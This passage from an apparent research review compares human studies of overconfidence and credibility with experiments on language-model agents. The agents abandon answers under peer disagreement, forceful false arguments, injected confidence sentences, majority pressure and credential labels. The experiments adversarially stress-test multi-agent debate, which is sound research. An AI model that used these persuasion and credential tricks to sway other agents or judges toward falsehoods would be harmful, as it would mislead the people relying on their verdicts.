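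The version with the right man may overstate how much people punish overconfidence. A witness who says he is certain that he recognised a face he could not have seen might be lying, and participants may have punished dishonesty as well as overconfidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella also note that a courtroom makes people think more about accuracy and evidence than they might elsewhere. And the participants learned the truth without effort from a source they had no reason to doubt, which colleagues and clients rarely do.

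### When the record is missing or costs something

Sah and colleagues studied what happens when the truth is harder to find out. In the first of their two studies of guessing weights from photographs, they gave each of 184 participants one of four fictional advisors, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident and either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all of them. Participants saw the true weight each time, and better estimates improved their chance of winning a $100 prize.

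The confident advisor who was always wrong got the lowest credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the unconfident advisor who was equally wrong. Among advisors who were right, confidence helped a little, with ratings of 4.00 for the confident advisor and 3.67 for the unconfident one. This fits the calibration hypothesis. But the advisor's confidence had no reliable effect on persuasion, which depended on accuracy. Participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisors and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones.

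The 54% is surprisingly high for an advisor who had just been wrong five times in a row. Participants may have kept listening because the researchers had told them that the advisor had seen a full-body photograph, while they had seen only head and shoulders. Even so, the bad record reduced the advisor's influence much less than one might expect from the ratings.

In the second study, 377 participants received free feedback about the advisor, received none, or could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could earn on each one. The results with free feedback were much the same as in the first study. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards confident advisors and 60% of the way towards unconfident ones, whether or not the advice was good.

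When participants had to pay for feedback, only 44% ever bought any. They bought it less often when the advisor was confident (0.63 times on average) than when the advisor was not (1.58 times). Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisors and 42% of the way towards unconfident ones. Among those who did buy it, the advisor's confidence made no difference (67% and 68%). The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence than the rest of the study because participants chose whether to buy, and the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

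In terms of the earlier calculation, sounding sure lowers *q*, the chance that anyone discovers the error. A participant would understandably not spend a ticket to check someone who claims 95% certainty. But as a result, the advisors whose mistakes have the most influence are the ones people check least.

Participants also seemed more cautious in rating advisors than in following their advice. Without feedback, they rated a confident and accurate advisor well below one whose accuracy they could see (3.54 against 4.41), but they moved their own estimates just as far towards the advisor's.

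Free feedback does not always expose overconfidence, however. The students in Price and Stone's experiments saw how the financial advisors' predictions turned out and still tended to prefer the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the students made no forecasts of their own and had no money at stake. The two advisors also always predicted the same direction for a stock and were both right on 18 of 24, but the overconfident one stated probabilities about 15 percentage points higher. His forecasts were therefore closer to the outcome on the 18 stocks they called correctly, and a student judging one stock at a time would prefer him on those 18. To see that he was overconfident, the student would have to compare his average confidence with his overall success rate, which few people do in their heads.

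### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

The studies of witnesses and advisors concern confidence expressed in words or numbers, while the status studies mostly concern confidence shown through behavior. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, proposed that this difference explains why exposed overconfidence damages some people's reputations and not others'. A test score can contradict someone who says she did better than nearly everyone, but someone who leans back and speaks loudly can later say that he never claimed anything. Tenney and colleagues call this *plausible deniability*.

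In their first experiment, 444 online participants chose a partner for a paid task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some read what two candidates had written about their performance in a practice round. The confident candidate claimed an excellent result, and the cautious one expected to be below average. Others watched short videos in which the candidates talked about themselves, for example where they came from, but not about the task. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and looked at the interviewer, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

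Before learning the scores, 68% of readers and 69% of viewers chose the confident candidate. Afterwards, 40% of readers still chose him, compared with 67% of viewers. Tenney and colleagues found almost the same split with a different task, with women as candidates, and with students who met the candidates in person. Across the four versions, 36% to 40% of participants chose a confident candidate with a poor or middling score if the confidence came from a written boast, compared with 65% to 67% if it came from the candidate's manner.

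In the first experiment, the confident candidate's ratings fell steeply in both conditions, by 1.59 points on a six-point scale among readers and 1.30 among viewers. The cautious candidate's ratings fell by 0.62 points among viewers but not at all among readers, who had seen him predict his own poor score. About two thirds of the difference between the conditions therefore came from readers' continued trust in the cautious man, rather than from punishment for boasting. This share was larger when the candidates were women and smaller, about 40%, in the live version, where the confident candidate was penalized more for his words. The benefit of stating doubts can evidently be about as large as the penalty for boasting.

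Tenney and colleagues then tested their explanation in further experiments. In one, both candidates claimed, after their poor scores were revealed, that they had never been confident. Participants found the confident candidate's denial more believable if he had shown his confidence only through his manner (3.63 out of 6) than if he had put it in writing (2.33). In another, all participants watched one man nod as he tapped fluently at a tablet and another hesitate over his. Half were told that the men were taking the emotion test, and half that they were rating products. After the poor scores were revealed, 63% of those who thought the men had been rating products chose the confident man, compared with 47% of those who thought they had been taking the test.

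So the channel matters mostly because a person's manner usually doesn't show what they are confident about. When viewers could connect the man's manner to the test, his advantage disappeared, though it did not clearly become a disadvantage, since 47% is not statistically different from an even split. Perhaps viewers in the other condition never thought he was confident about the test, so he had nothing to deny. A further experiment makes this less likely, because participants who watched advisors on video with the sound off still judged the confident one to be surer of his specific decisions, by 4.91 to 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

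### Whether speakers respond to the penalty

Punishing overconfidence will make speakers more careful only if they notice the punishment. In four experiments and a survey of professional advisors, Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* compared people who gave advice with people who made the same kind of judgments privately. The advisors expressed more overconfidence, and continued to after recipients had punished them for it. They deliberately expressed more confidence when they expected others to assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests.

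Van Zant suggests that advisors may be so used to inflating their confidence that they keep doing it after it stops working. Feedback is also noisy, and clients who leave rarely explain why. The penalty may therefore help listeners choose better advisors without making the advisors any more honest. The status-enhancement account holds that overconfident people sincerely believe in themselves, but Van Zant found no sign that self-deception explained the extra confidence advisors put on for an audience. The two ideas can both be right, since an advisor may sincerely overrate their judgment and then exaggerate further for the client.

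### Where the two views part

Both views predict that confident people gain influence while nobody can check them, and the experiments support this. The views differ on what happens once people's performance is known. The calibration hypothesis predicts that an overconfident person will then end up worse off than a modest person who performed equally badly. Kennedy and colleagues found no such penalty when they announced group members' true ranks.

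The table sets out what observers could learn in each study, what it cost them and how the speaker had shown confidence.

| Study | What observers learned | Cost | Channel | How the confident speaker fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2012 | Nothing definite | Not available | Manner and talk | Gained status |
| Sah and colleagues, no feedback | Nothing | Not available | Written percentage | More persuasive |
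| Sah and colleagues, paid feedback | Track record, if they bought it | One lottery ticket each time | Written percentage | More persuasive |
| Sah and colleagues, free feedback | Track record | Free | Written percentage | Least credible when wrong |
| Price and Stone | Track record | Free | Numbers | Often preferred |
| Kennedy and colleagues | True rank | Free | Mostly manner | No penalty |
| Tenney and colleagues, written claims | Poor or average score | Free | Words | Usually passed over |
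| Tenney and colleagues, general manner | Poor or average score | Free | Manner | Usually preferred |
| Tenney and colleagues, manner during the test | Poor score | Free | Manner tied to a task | About level |
| Pozzi and Mazzarella, error | One error | Free | Words | Less credible |
| Pozzi and Mazzarella, error and its cause | One error and strong evidence | Free | Words | About level |

The studies disagree mostly because they differ in whether observers had to pay to learn the truth and in how speakers conveyed confidence. Confident speakers did well when observers never learned the truth or had to pay for it. When the truth was free, they generally lost out if they had made a checkable claim and kept their advantage if they had only looked confident. Price and Stone's students are the exception, perhaps because overconfidence is hard to spot one forecast at a time.

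Some of these distinctions are better supported than others. Sah and colleagues randomly assigned people to free, paid or no feedback, and Tenney and colleagues randomly assigned them to written claims or videos, so these comparisons show that cost and channel make a difference. The comparison with Kennedy and colleagues is weaker because their participants worked together in groups, while most of the others judged strangers from a few sentences or a short video, and because Tenney and colleagues developed the idea of deniability partly to explain Kennedy and colleagues' 2013 result.

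The two sets of studies also share researchers. Moore co-wrote several of the status papers and worked on the advisor experiments, and he and Anderson both worked on the 2019 paper. It is reassuring that they were willing to test their own earlier claims, but the overlap makes Pozzi and Mazzarella's independent result with witnesses more valuable than its modest sample would suggest.

The remaining dispute is about how often ordinary life resembles the rows with free and specific feedback. Sah and colleagues cite weather forecasters and sports tipsters as people whose records anyone can check, and political candidates and management consultants as people whose predictions are too vague, conditional or distant to check. The status-enhancement account will describe the second group better. It may also describe many meetings, where people seldom attach a number to what they say and nobody writes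 down who was sure.

A decisive test would need a group that works together for weeks, whose members state their predictions aloud, see them scored, and then rate one another's status. The seven-week study of MBA teams did not score predictions, and the experiments that did lasted only minutes. Until a study combines scoring with a longer period, it is unclear whether a run of exposed errors would lower the status a confident colleague had gained before the scoring began.

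## The view that language-model agents yield to confident peers

A study that followed a confident colleague through weeks of scored predictions would be expensive to run with people but cheap with language-model agents, which can answer thousands of questions in a day. So far, though, researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether an agent gives up its own answer more readily when a peer seems sure.

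People who hold this view expect language-model agents to defer to confident peers as humans do. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) took this hypothesis from studies of people and concluded in *Herd Behavior* that it also holds for agents. In their account, agents follow a peer most often when their own confidence is low and they perceive the peer's as high.

### Unsure agents and disagreeing peers

Cho and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent first answered a multiple-choice question, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option. They called the probability of the chosen option the agent's *self-confidence*, a form of implicit confidence. Then they asked the question again with an added line such as "Agent A thinks the answer is B", and checked whether the agent's choice changed.

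The researchers simulated the peer instead of using a second model. They gave it the option that the agent itself had rated most likely, second most likely or least likely, or an option drawn at random. They used six sets of questions, three with correct answers and three about opinions or social situations. The table gives the share of answers that changed, for the three factual sets and for all six together.

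| Answer attributed to the peer | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own answer | 3% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Its second choice | 51% | 58% | 9% | 48% |
| A random option | 31% | 40% | 4% | 33% |
| Its least likely option | 25% | 37% | 4% | 29% |

The agent changed its answer far more often when a peer backed its second choice than when a peer backed its least likely option. Four other OpenAI models showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1, for example, changed 45% of its answers in the first case and 29% in the second. Cho and colleagues also plotted the share of changed answers against both kinds of confidence. The share was highest when the agent gave its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. The paper doesn't summarize the pattern in a single coefficient, so the 19-point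 difference in the last column is the simplest guide to its size.

For this result, Cho and colleagues define "perceived confidence" as the probability that the agent itself gave to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The peer expresses no certainty. In the restaurant example, this would be like measuring how sure Ava seems by asking Ben how much he already liked the idea of Thai Break. Ben is more likely to agree if he already half wanted to go there, but that doesn't show whether Ava's manner persuaded him.

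An agent that pays no attention to how confident its peers are would produce the same pattern. Suppose it gives its own answer the probability *p*₁ and the peer's answer *p*₂, and treats the peer's opinion as evidence that multiplies the odds of the peer's answer against its own by *k*. It will switch when

*k* × *p*₂ > *p*₁, or equivalently *k* > *p*₁ / *p*₂

If an agent gives its own answer a probability of 0.45 and a peer's answer 0.40, any weight *k* above 1.125 on the peer's answer will make it switch, so the peer need only be slightly better than a guesser. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.02, *k* has to exceed 22.5. An agent that gives every peer the same modest weight will therefore switch most often when it is unsure and the rival answer already seems plausible.

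The definition also rules out the case that matters most in the human studies, where two people are both sure and disagree. Since the probabilities add up to one, an agent that is 90% sure of its own answer can assign at most 10% to the peer's answer. The experiment does show that the listener's own uncertainty matters, as it does for people.

Yielding lowered the agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 45% to 41% when the peer backed their second choice. Half of the answers changed, so most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or were offset by corrections. The setup made a drop likely, because a peer who always backs the agent's second choice is wrong whenever the agent starts out right.

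### How far an agent moves

A peer's opinion should count for more if the peer is usually right, but the agents in *Herd Behavior* normally had no information about their peers' accuracy. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, supplied it in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, told it that another language model, "known to have 70% accuracy" on such questions, had answered, and let it choose again. The other model was invented, so the researchers could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100% and make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

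They tested mainly Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. They measured its confidence from its probabilities, which they rescaled to match its accuracy more closely. They also varied whether the model saw its own first answer or "xx" in its place on the second attempt.

Opposing advice changed 85.0% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The averages Kumaran and colleagues report imply that only about 12% of answers changed when the first answer was hidden and no advice was given, which gives an idea of how many changes came from chance alone.

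The model moved further for advisers with higher stated accuracy, so it used the label. It also moved much further than the label justified. With two options, the correct calculation is short. If the model is sure of its answer with probability *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, the probability that the model was right becomes

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This is below one half exactly when *a* is greater than *p*, so a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

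| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On questions with two options, Gemma usually switched to the answer of an adviser who was right half the time, no better than chance, unless it was at least 77% sure of its own. Kumaran and colleagues found that, on average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is nearly correct. For example, a model that is 80% sure should drop to about 63% when a 70%-accurate adviser disagrees. At the average rate of overreaction, it would drop to about 37% and change its answer.

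After Kumaran and colleagues' rescaling, the model's probabilities still differed from its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. If the model was less accurate than its probabilities implied, part of its readiness to change its answer was justified. But this doesn't justify its switches to the coin-toss adviser's answer, because a coin toss gave it no reason to switch, however confident it was.

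An agent in a debate normally sees its own earlier answer, so the 39.2% is a better guide than the 85.0%. Seeing that answer made the model more confident in it even without new information. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so it seems to depend on the answer being the model's own. Even with the answer visible, and after allowing for this boost in confidence, the model reacted to opposing advice about twice as strongly as it should have.

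GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers could not access the probabilities needed to check it for overreaction. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did about as well on the questions but did not follow the advice at all, so the tendency is common but not universal.

These results partly support the view that agents yield to confident peers, because an agent that gives too much weight to contradiction has little protection against a peer who is confident but wrong. But the experimenter provides the accuracy label, which describes the adviser's record, and the adviser never says how confident it is. Sah and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw only how confident an adviser was and had to find out how accurate he was.

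The coin-toss result also affects how to read any other experiment of this kind. If an assertive peer changes 40% of an agent's answers, confidence could have had a large effect, or none if a hesitant peer would also have changed 40%. Researchers need to measure how often the agent changes its answers when a peer merely disagrees.

### Forceful falsehoods before a judge

Unlike people, agents can usually show confidence only through words and numbers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that designers of debates rarely ask agents for their confidence, and that agents that receive a peer's confidence may not give it the right weight. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to train agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use their peers' scores. The trained agents' behavior is not evidence that untrained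 agents do the same.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested the effect of forceful wording more directly. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. One agent received the correct answer and had to explain it neutrally. Another received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully and emotionally, without expressing doubt. A third agent, the judge, read both arguments in random order, chose one as correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. All three agents used the same model family.

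One of their examples is whether sharks can get cancer. The neutral answer is that they can, while the persuasive one begins "Absolutely not" and adds that sharks have a unique immune system.

The *persuasion override rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also calculate a weighted version, in which a mistake counts for more if the judge was surer of it. The weight is the product of two measures of the judge's certainty. The first is its rating divided by five. The second is the larger of the probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as its final answer, after the two are scaled to add up to one. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a weight of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

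Here is how the calculation would go for five invented questions.

| Question | Judge's choice | Rating | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True answer | 5 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 2 | True answer | 4 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| 3 | False answer | 4 | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| 4 | True answer | 3 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| 5 | False answer | 2 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

The judge was wrong on two questions out of five, so the plain override rate is 40%. The weights add up to 3.066, and the weights for the two mistakes add up to 0.976, so the weighted rate is 0.976 / 3.066, or about 32%. The weighted rate is lower because the judge was less sure when it was wrong. If the two mistakes had been on questions 1 and 3, the weighted rate would have been about 55%.

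The confidence-weighted rate measures how firmly the judge believes a falsehood, which matters if another agent or a person will rely on the verdict. It does not measure how confident the persuasive agent sounded.

Agarwal and Khanna ran the test on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, giving both speakers the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300. The weighted rate was generally lowest at about 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, the models differed. They also differed in their confidence in wrong answers.

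| Model | Weighted override rate at longer lengths | Judge's confidence in false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | Stayed fairly low | Stated confidence stayed fairly high |
| Mistral 7B | Rose again | Much the same as for true answers |
| Granite 3.2 8B | Rose mildly by 300 words | Much the same as for true answers |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Rose mildly by 300 words | Fell as answers got longer |
| Qwen 14B | No single trend reported | Fell as answers got longer |

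As a judge, Phi-4 was among the harder models to mislead at length, but its stated confidence gave little sign of when it had been misled. Most of the models were also misled more on questions that TruthfulQA doesn't class as adversarial (designed to trick models). Agarwal and Khanna suggest that a judge may be less suspicious of a falsehood when the question looks ordinary.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a confident speaker winning over a listener while being wrong. But the forceful agent always defended the false answer and the calm agent always defended the true one, so the result can't be attributed to confidence alone. Besides sounding sure, the forceful agent used emotive language and gave different reasons. The judge may also have believed the falsehood before reading either answer, since TruthfulQA consists of questions on which models tend to repeat popular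 mistakes. Separating these explanations would require at least a calm agent defending the false answer, and preferably also a forceful agent defending the true one.

### One sentence of confidence

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model could answer a question itself or call a tool, such as search, for help. The researchers stopped the model just before it finished reasoning, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. They kept everything else the same.

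The outcome was delegation, meaning how often the model called the tool. The swing was the delegation rate after the sentence of doubt minus the rate after the sentence of confidence. Its median across nine open models and two sets of questions was 20.6 percentage points. Doubt led to more delegation than confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set, but the swing ranged from 1.3 to 66.5 points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, had swings of 53 to 70 points.

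Saxena and Upadhyay then checked whether the models changed course on the right questions. They had each model answer every question without the tool, to see which ones it could solve itself and which it should delegate. A median of 42% of the changes went the right way, 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been made at random. The models reacted to the sentence "I do not feel confident" largely regardless of whether it was true of them.

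The models had some ability to recognize questions they would get wrong. Without the added sentence, they called the tool more often on these questions than on those they would have got right in 17 of the 18 combinations, though the median difference was only 5.6 points. Some also responded to the sentence selectively. On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B had a swing of 14 points, and 58% of its changes went the right way, 19 points better than chance. Gemma4-E4B had a swing of 66.5 points on the same questions but did no better than chance.

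The added sentence appears in the model's own reasoning, in the first person, where a peer's message would never be. Saxena and Upadhyay also tried attributing the sentence to an expert, but in 16 of the 18 combinations the first-person version affected the model at least as much. The outcome also differs from yielding, because the model decides whether to use a tool and does not adopt anyone's answer.

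Another of their tests is evidence that models can react strongly to a sentence about confidence without being quick to defer in general. They offered the models a free expert that, according to the prompt, would return a correct worked answer. The models still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, depending mostly on the question set.

### Separating confidence from the argument

*Nudgeability* isolates the effect of confident wording, but its experiment doesn't include a peer. Agarwal and Khanna include a confident speaker but can't separate the effect of its confidence from that of its arguments. The table shows how each experiment introduced confidence.

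| Study | What stood for confidence | Did a peer express it? | What else changed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | The agent's own probability for the peer's answer | No | How plausible the answer was |
| Kumaran and colleagues | The adviser's stated accuracy | No, the experimenter supplied it | Nothing, but it describes a record |
| Agarwal and Khanna | Forceful wording | Yes | Truth, reasons and emotional tone |
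| Saxena and Upadhyay | One sentence in the model's reasoning | No | Almost nothing |

Testing the confidence heuristic requires giving an agent the same argument from a peer in a hedged version and an assertive version, and none of these four experiments does that. The closest human experiment is the replication with restaurant reviews, where expressing certainty made a reviewer only slightly more persuasive.

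Other researchers have developed parts of the method. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) has an agent make an audit judgment and then sends it a message that disagrees without giving a reason. The message leaves out reasons because arguments for stricter and more lenient judgments would contain different information. The study also includes a neutral message that thanks the agent and asks it to confirm or revise its answer, to measure how much an estimate drifts merely because someone asks again. It varied who disagreed, but not how sure that person sounded.

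*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates the answer in a peer's message from the reasoning behind it. The experimenters also make the agent answer after reading its peers' messages but before writing any reasoning of its own, and compare it with an agent that works alone using the same amount of computation. This method could show whether a word such as "definitely" influences the agent through the answer it accompanies or by changing how the agent reads the argument. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), peers' rhetorical strategies affected the final decision of an agent that consulted them, but a strategy can change the reasons peers give as well as their tone.

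A simple, direct test would vary only how confidently a peer's message is worded. In the earlier example, an agent wrongly counted 39 as a prime and gave five as the number of primes between 20 and 40. One version of its message could read "The answer is definitely five, because 23, 29, 31, 37 and 39 are prime", and another could replace "is definitely" with "may be". A third version, with neither "definitely" nor "may", would show whether assertive wording adds influence or hedging reduces it. The receiving agent would see each version in a separate run. The researcher would also need messages with correct arguments, since an agent that follows assertive peers only when their arguments are sound is not making a mistake.

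If a hedged message changed 40% of answers and an assertive one 45%, a researcher would need about 1,500 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both versions used the same questions. That is a small experiment to run on agents. It would be worth repeating with "I am 95% sure" and "I am 60% sure" in place of the adverbs, because some debate systems pass numbers between agents and others pass only text.

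Even if the assertive message did win more often, the receiving agent would be at fault only if it kept giving extra weight to assertive peers after seeing that their wording was no guide to accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to show the agent more than one question.

### Influence over many questions

None of the experiments by Cho, Kumaran, Agarwal, Saxena or their co-authors measures status, because each presents a question, records the agent's response and starts again. The agents in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* exchange answers for five rounds, but every round is about the same question.

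Human group members remember who sounded sure last week. An agent can use only what is in its prompt or in a separate store that the program lets it consult, and the agents in *Herd Behavior* had no such store. If the program starts each question with an empty record, a confident agent can persuade the others every time without gaining any influence for the next question. It may persuade them again because it sounds sure again, which would look like status in a table of results. The results would show status in the human sense only if the others still followed the agent after it stopped sounding sure.

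Researchers could test this with two named peers who are both right 60% of the time. One would claim to be 95% sure of every answer and the other 60% sure. The agent would keep a record of 80 questions with both peers. On the next 20, the peers would answer without stating their confidence, and the researchers would count how often the agent followed each one. The record would include the correct answers in only half of the runs.

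If agents behave like Sah and colleagues' participants, the peer who claimed 95% will have more influence when the record doesn't show who was right, and no advantage when it does. The agents might also treat the two peers alike in both cases once the percentages are removed. Cho and colleagues note that their agents could not adapt over time, and that this might have weakened or strengthened the agents' tendency to follow one another.

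## The view that agents yield to numbers, credentials and arguments rather than confidence

An agent that correctly counted four primes between 20 and 40 might switch to five after a peer tells it that the answer is "definitely five". The word "definitely" may have caused the switch, but there are other possible causes. Two other peers may also have said five, or the program may have introduced the sender as a mathematician. The message may have listed 39 as a fifth prime, and the agent may not have noticed that it is 3 times 13. The agent might also have switched if the program had only asked it to think again.

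People who favour this explanation accept that agents often change their answers in a discussion, but doubt that a peer's expressed confidence causes many of the changes. No single paper argues for the whole view, which rests on experiments that measured other causes and found large effects.

### Changing an answer without any peer

A language model can change its answer with no peer involved. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 198 graduate-level science questions to GPT-4o three times each with identical prompts. Two answers to the same question disagreed 22.4% of the time. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt showed its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to "reconsider" instead.

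Their main experiment measures this instability and subtracts it. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which Cho and colleagues also used. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the researchers had complete records for 1,040 of them. That gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. Every agent then answered again in three separate runs, each of which started from its first answer:

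- In the reflection run, it saw only its own first answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- In the answers-only run, it also saw the answers of its four peers.
- In the reasoning run, it saw the peers' answers and their reasoning.

Hao and colleagues counted a case as reconsideration if the agent changed its answer in the reflection run, whatever it did in the other runs. If the agent kept its answer there but took a peer's answer in the answers-only run, they called it strict conformity. If it kept its answer in both and took a peer's answer only in the reasoning run, they called it reasoning-only adoption.

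| Pattern | Cases | Share of all cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1,923 | 37% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 9% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| No change in any run | 1,687 | 32% | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 | 3% | | | |

Reconsideration was twice as common as strict conformity. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing their peers' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases they also changed them without seeing any peers' answers, so not every change was conformity.

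The 960 cases may still include some chance changes, because each agent had only one reflection run, which could miss an unstable answer. In 1,094 cases, an agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers but not on reflection, and in 581 cases it did the opposite. If chance produced the 581, it probably produced about as many of the 1,094, which leaves roughly 500 changes, or 10% of all cases, that only the peers can explain. This rough estimate is probably too low, since peers who agree with an agent can also keep it from changing its answer.

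The 37% comes from questions on which the copies had already disagreed, where a model's answers are least settled. The rate also varies widely between models. On the same question set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its contested answers on reflection and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers (48%) after seeing its peers. Researchers therefore need to measure this baseline for each model they test.

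### How sure the agents were beforehand

If unsure agents yield and sure ones don't, the groups in the table should differ in confidence before the discussion. In the first round, Hao and colleagues recorded each agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and its implicit confidence, taken from the probability of its chosen answer.

| Group | Average stated confidence | Average implicit confidence |
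|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| Strict conformity | 96.7 | 85.8 |
| No change in any run | 97.4 | 88.6 |

The agents that conformed were less sure than the stable ones by 0.7 points on the first measure and 2.8 on the second, which are gaps of only about 0.1 and 0.15 standard deviations. Stated confidence had little room to vary because the agents claimed to be almost certain of nearly everything. Hao and colleagues did not report the averages for reasoning-only adoption.

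These figures weaken one half of the claim in *Herd Behavior*, that agents yield when they are unsure of themselves. The experiment didn't test the other half, about how sure the peer seems, because no agent saw a peer's confidence.

In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had first answered correctly, and showed each model three anonymous peers who backed the same wrong answer and one who backed the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. This time, the models had been much less sure of the answers they abandoned, by 1.3 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Qwen3-Plus. The two results probably differ because the second test included many easy questions. An agent's confidence can distinguish easy questions from hard ones without reliably predicting which of the hard ones it will give way on.

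### How many peers disagree

On the contested questions, the number of peers on each side predicted yielding much better. Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had started with the right answer and kept it on reflection. When none of an agent's four peers shared that answer, 68% of these agents switched to a peer's wrong answer. The share fell to 42% when one peer had the right answer, 22% when two did and 6% when three did.

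The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which of these agents would switch. They measured how often it ranked an agent that switched above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.79 using only four facts about how the peers' answers were distributed. It scored 0.48, no better than guessing, when it used only the four other facts, which covered things such as the agent's confidence and the length of its reasoning.

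Peers in an ordinary debate are more likely to agree on easy questions, so those percentages reflect both the pressure of numbers and the difficulty of the question. To separate the two, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had got wrong and varied only the answers of its four peers, who gave no reasons or expressions of certainty. When all four peers were wrong, the agent got 5.6% of these questions right. One correct peer raised its accuracy to 14.0%, two raised it to 61.2%, and three to 89.2%.

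The jump came when the correct side equalled the wrong side in number. Changgeon Ko and colleagues found a similar threshold in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent makes the final decision after reading the answers and reasons of five peers, some of which are told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. Replacing the deciding agent with a reasoning model did not remove the problem.

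Agents are often right to follow the majority. If a question has two options and an agent's peers are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, every peer who disagrees divides the odds in favour of the agent's answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An agent that is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. It should be about 79% sure after one peer disagrees and about 41% sure after three, at which point it should switch.

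That reasoning fails when the peers share their errors. Three peers who always make the same mistakes provide only as much evidence as one, so the agent should stay at 79%. Copies of one model are much closer to this case than three strangers are. An agent that relies on the number of peers who agree therefore gives copies too much weight, whether or not they sound confident.

### Who the peers are supposed to be

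Changing the label on peers can change their influence even when their answers stay the same. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models on nine tasks. They first checked that a model could answer a question alone, then showed it the question again with the same wrong answer from seven scripted participants, each given as a bare letter. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, human participants went along with the wrong answer on about 32% of the critical trials, where actors gave obviously wrong judgments about the lengths of lines.

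The researchers then labelled the participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems and told the model that it held the same credential. Participants with these labels persuaded the model 23.5% of the time, up from 13.3%. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own standing, they persuaded it 19.6% of the time, so the credential alone accounts for about 6 of the 10 points and the shared membership for the rest. Participants labelled as lacking the credential persuaded it 6.2% of the time.

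Neither credential is evidence of ability. A safety audit doesn't show that a system can answer science questions, and the models could not check that the audit had taken place. When one participant without the credential gave the right answer against a credentialed majority, the models followed the majority 35.8% of the time, more often than when nobody dissented. The contrast may have drawn their attention to the labels.

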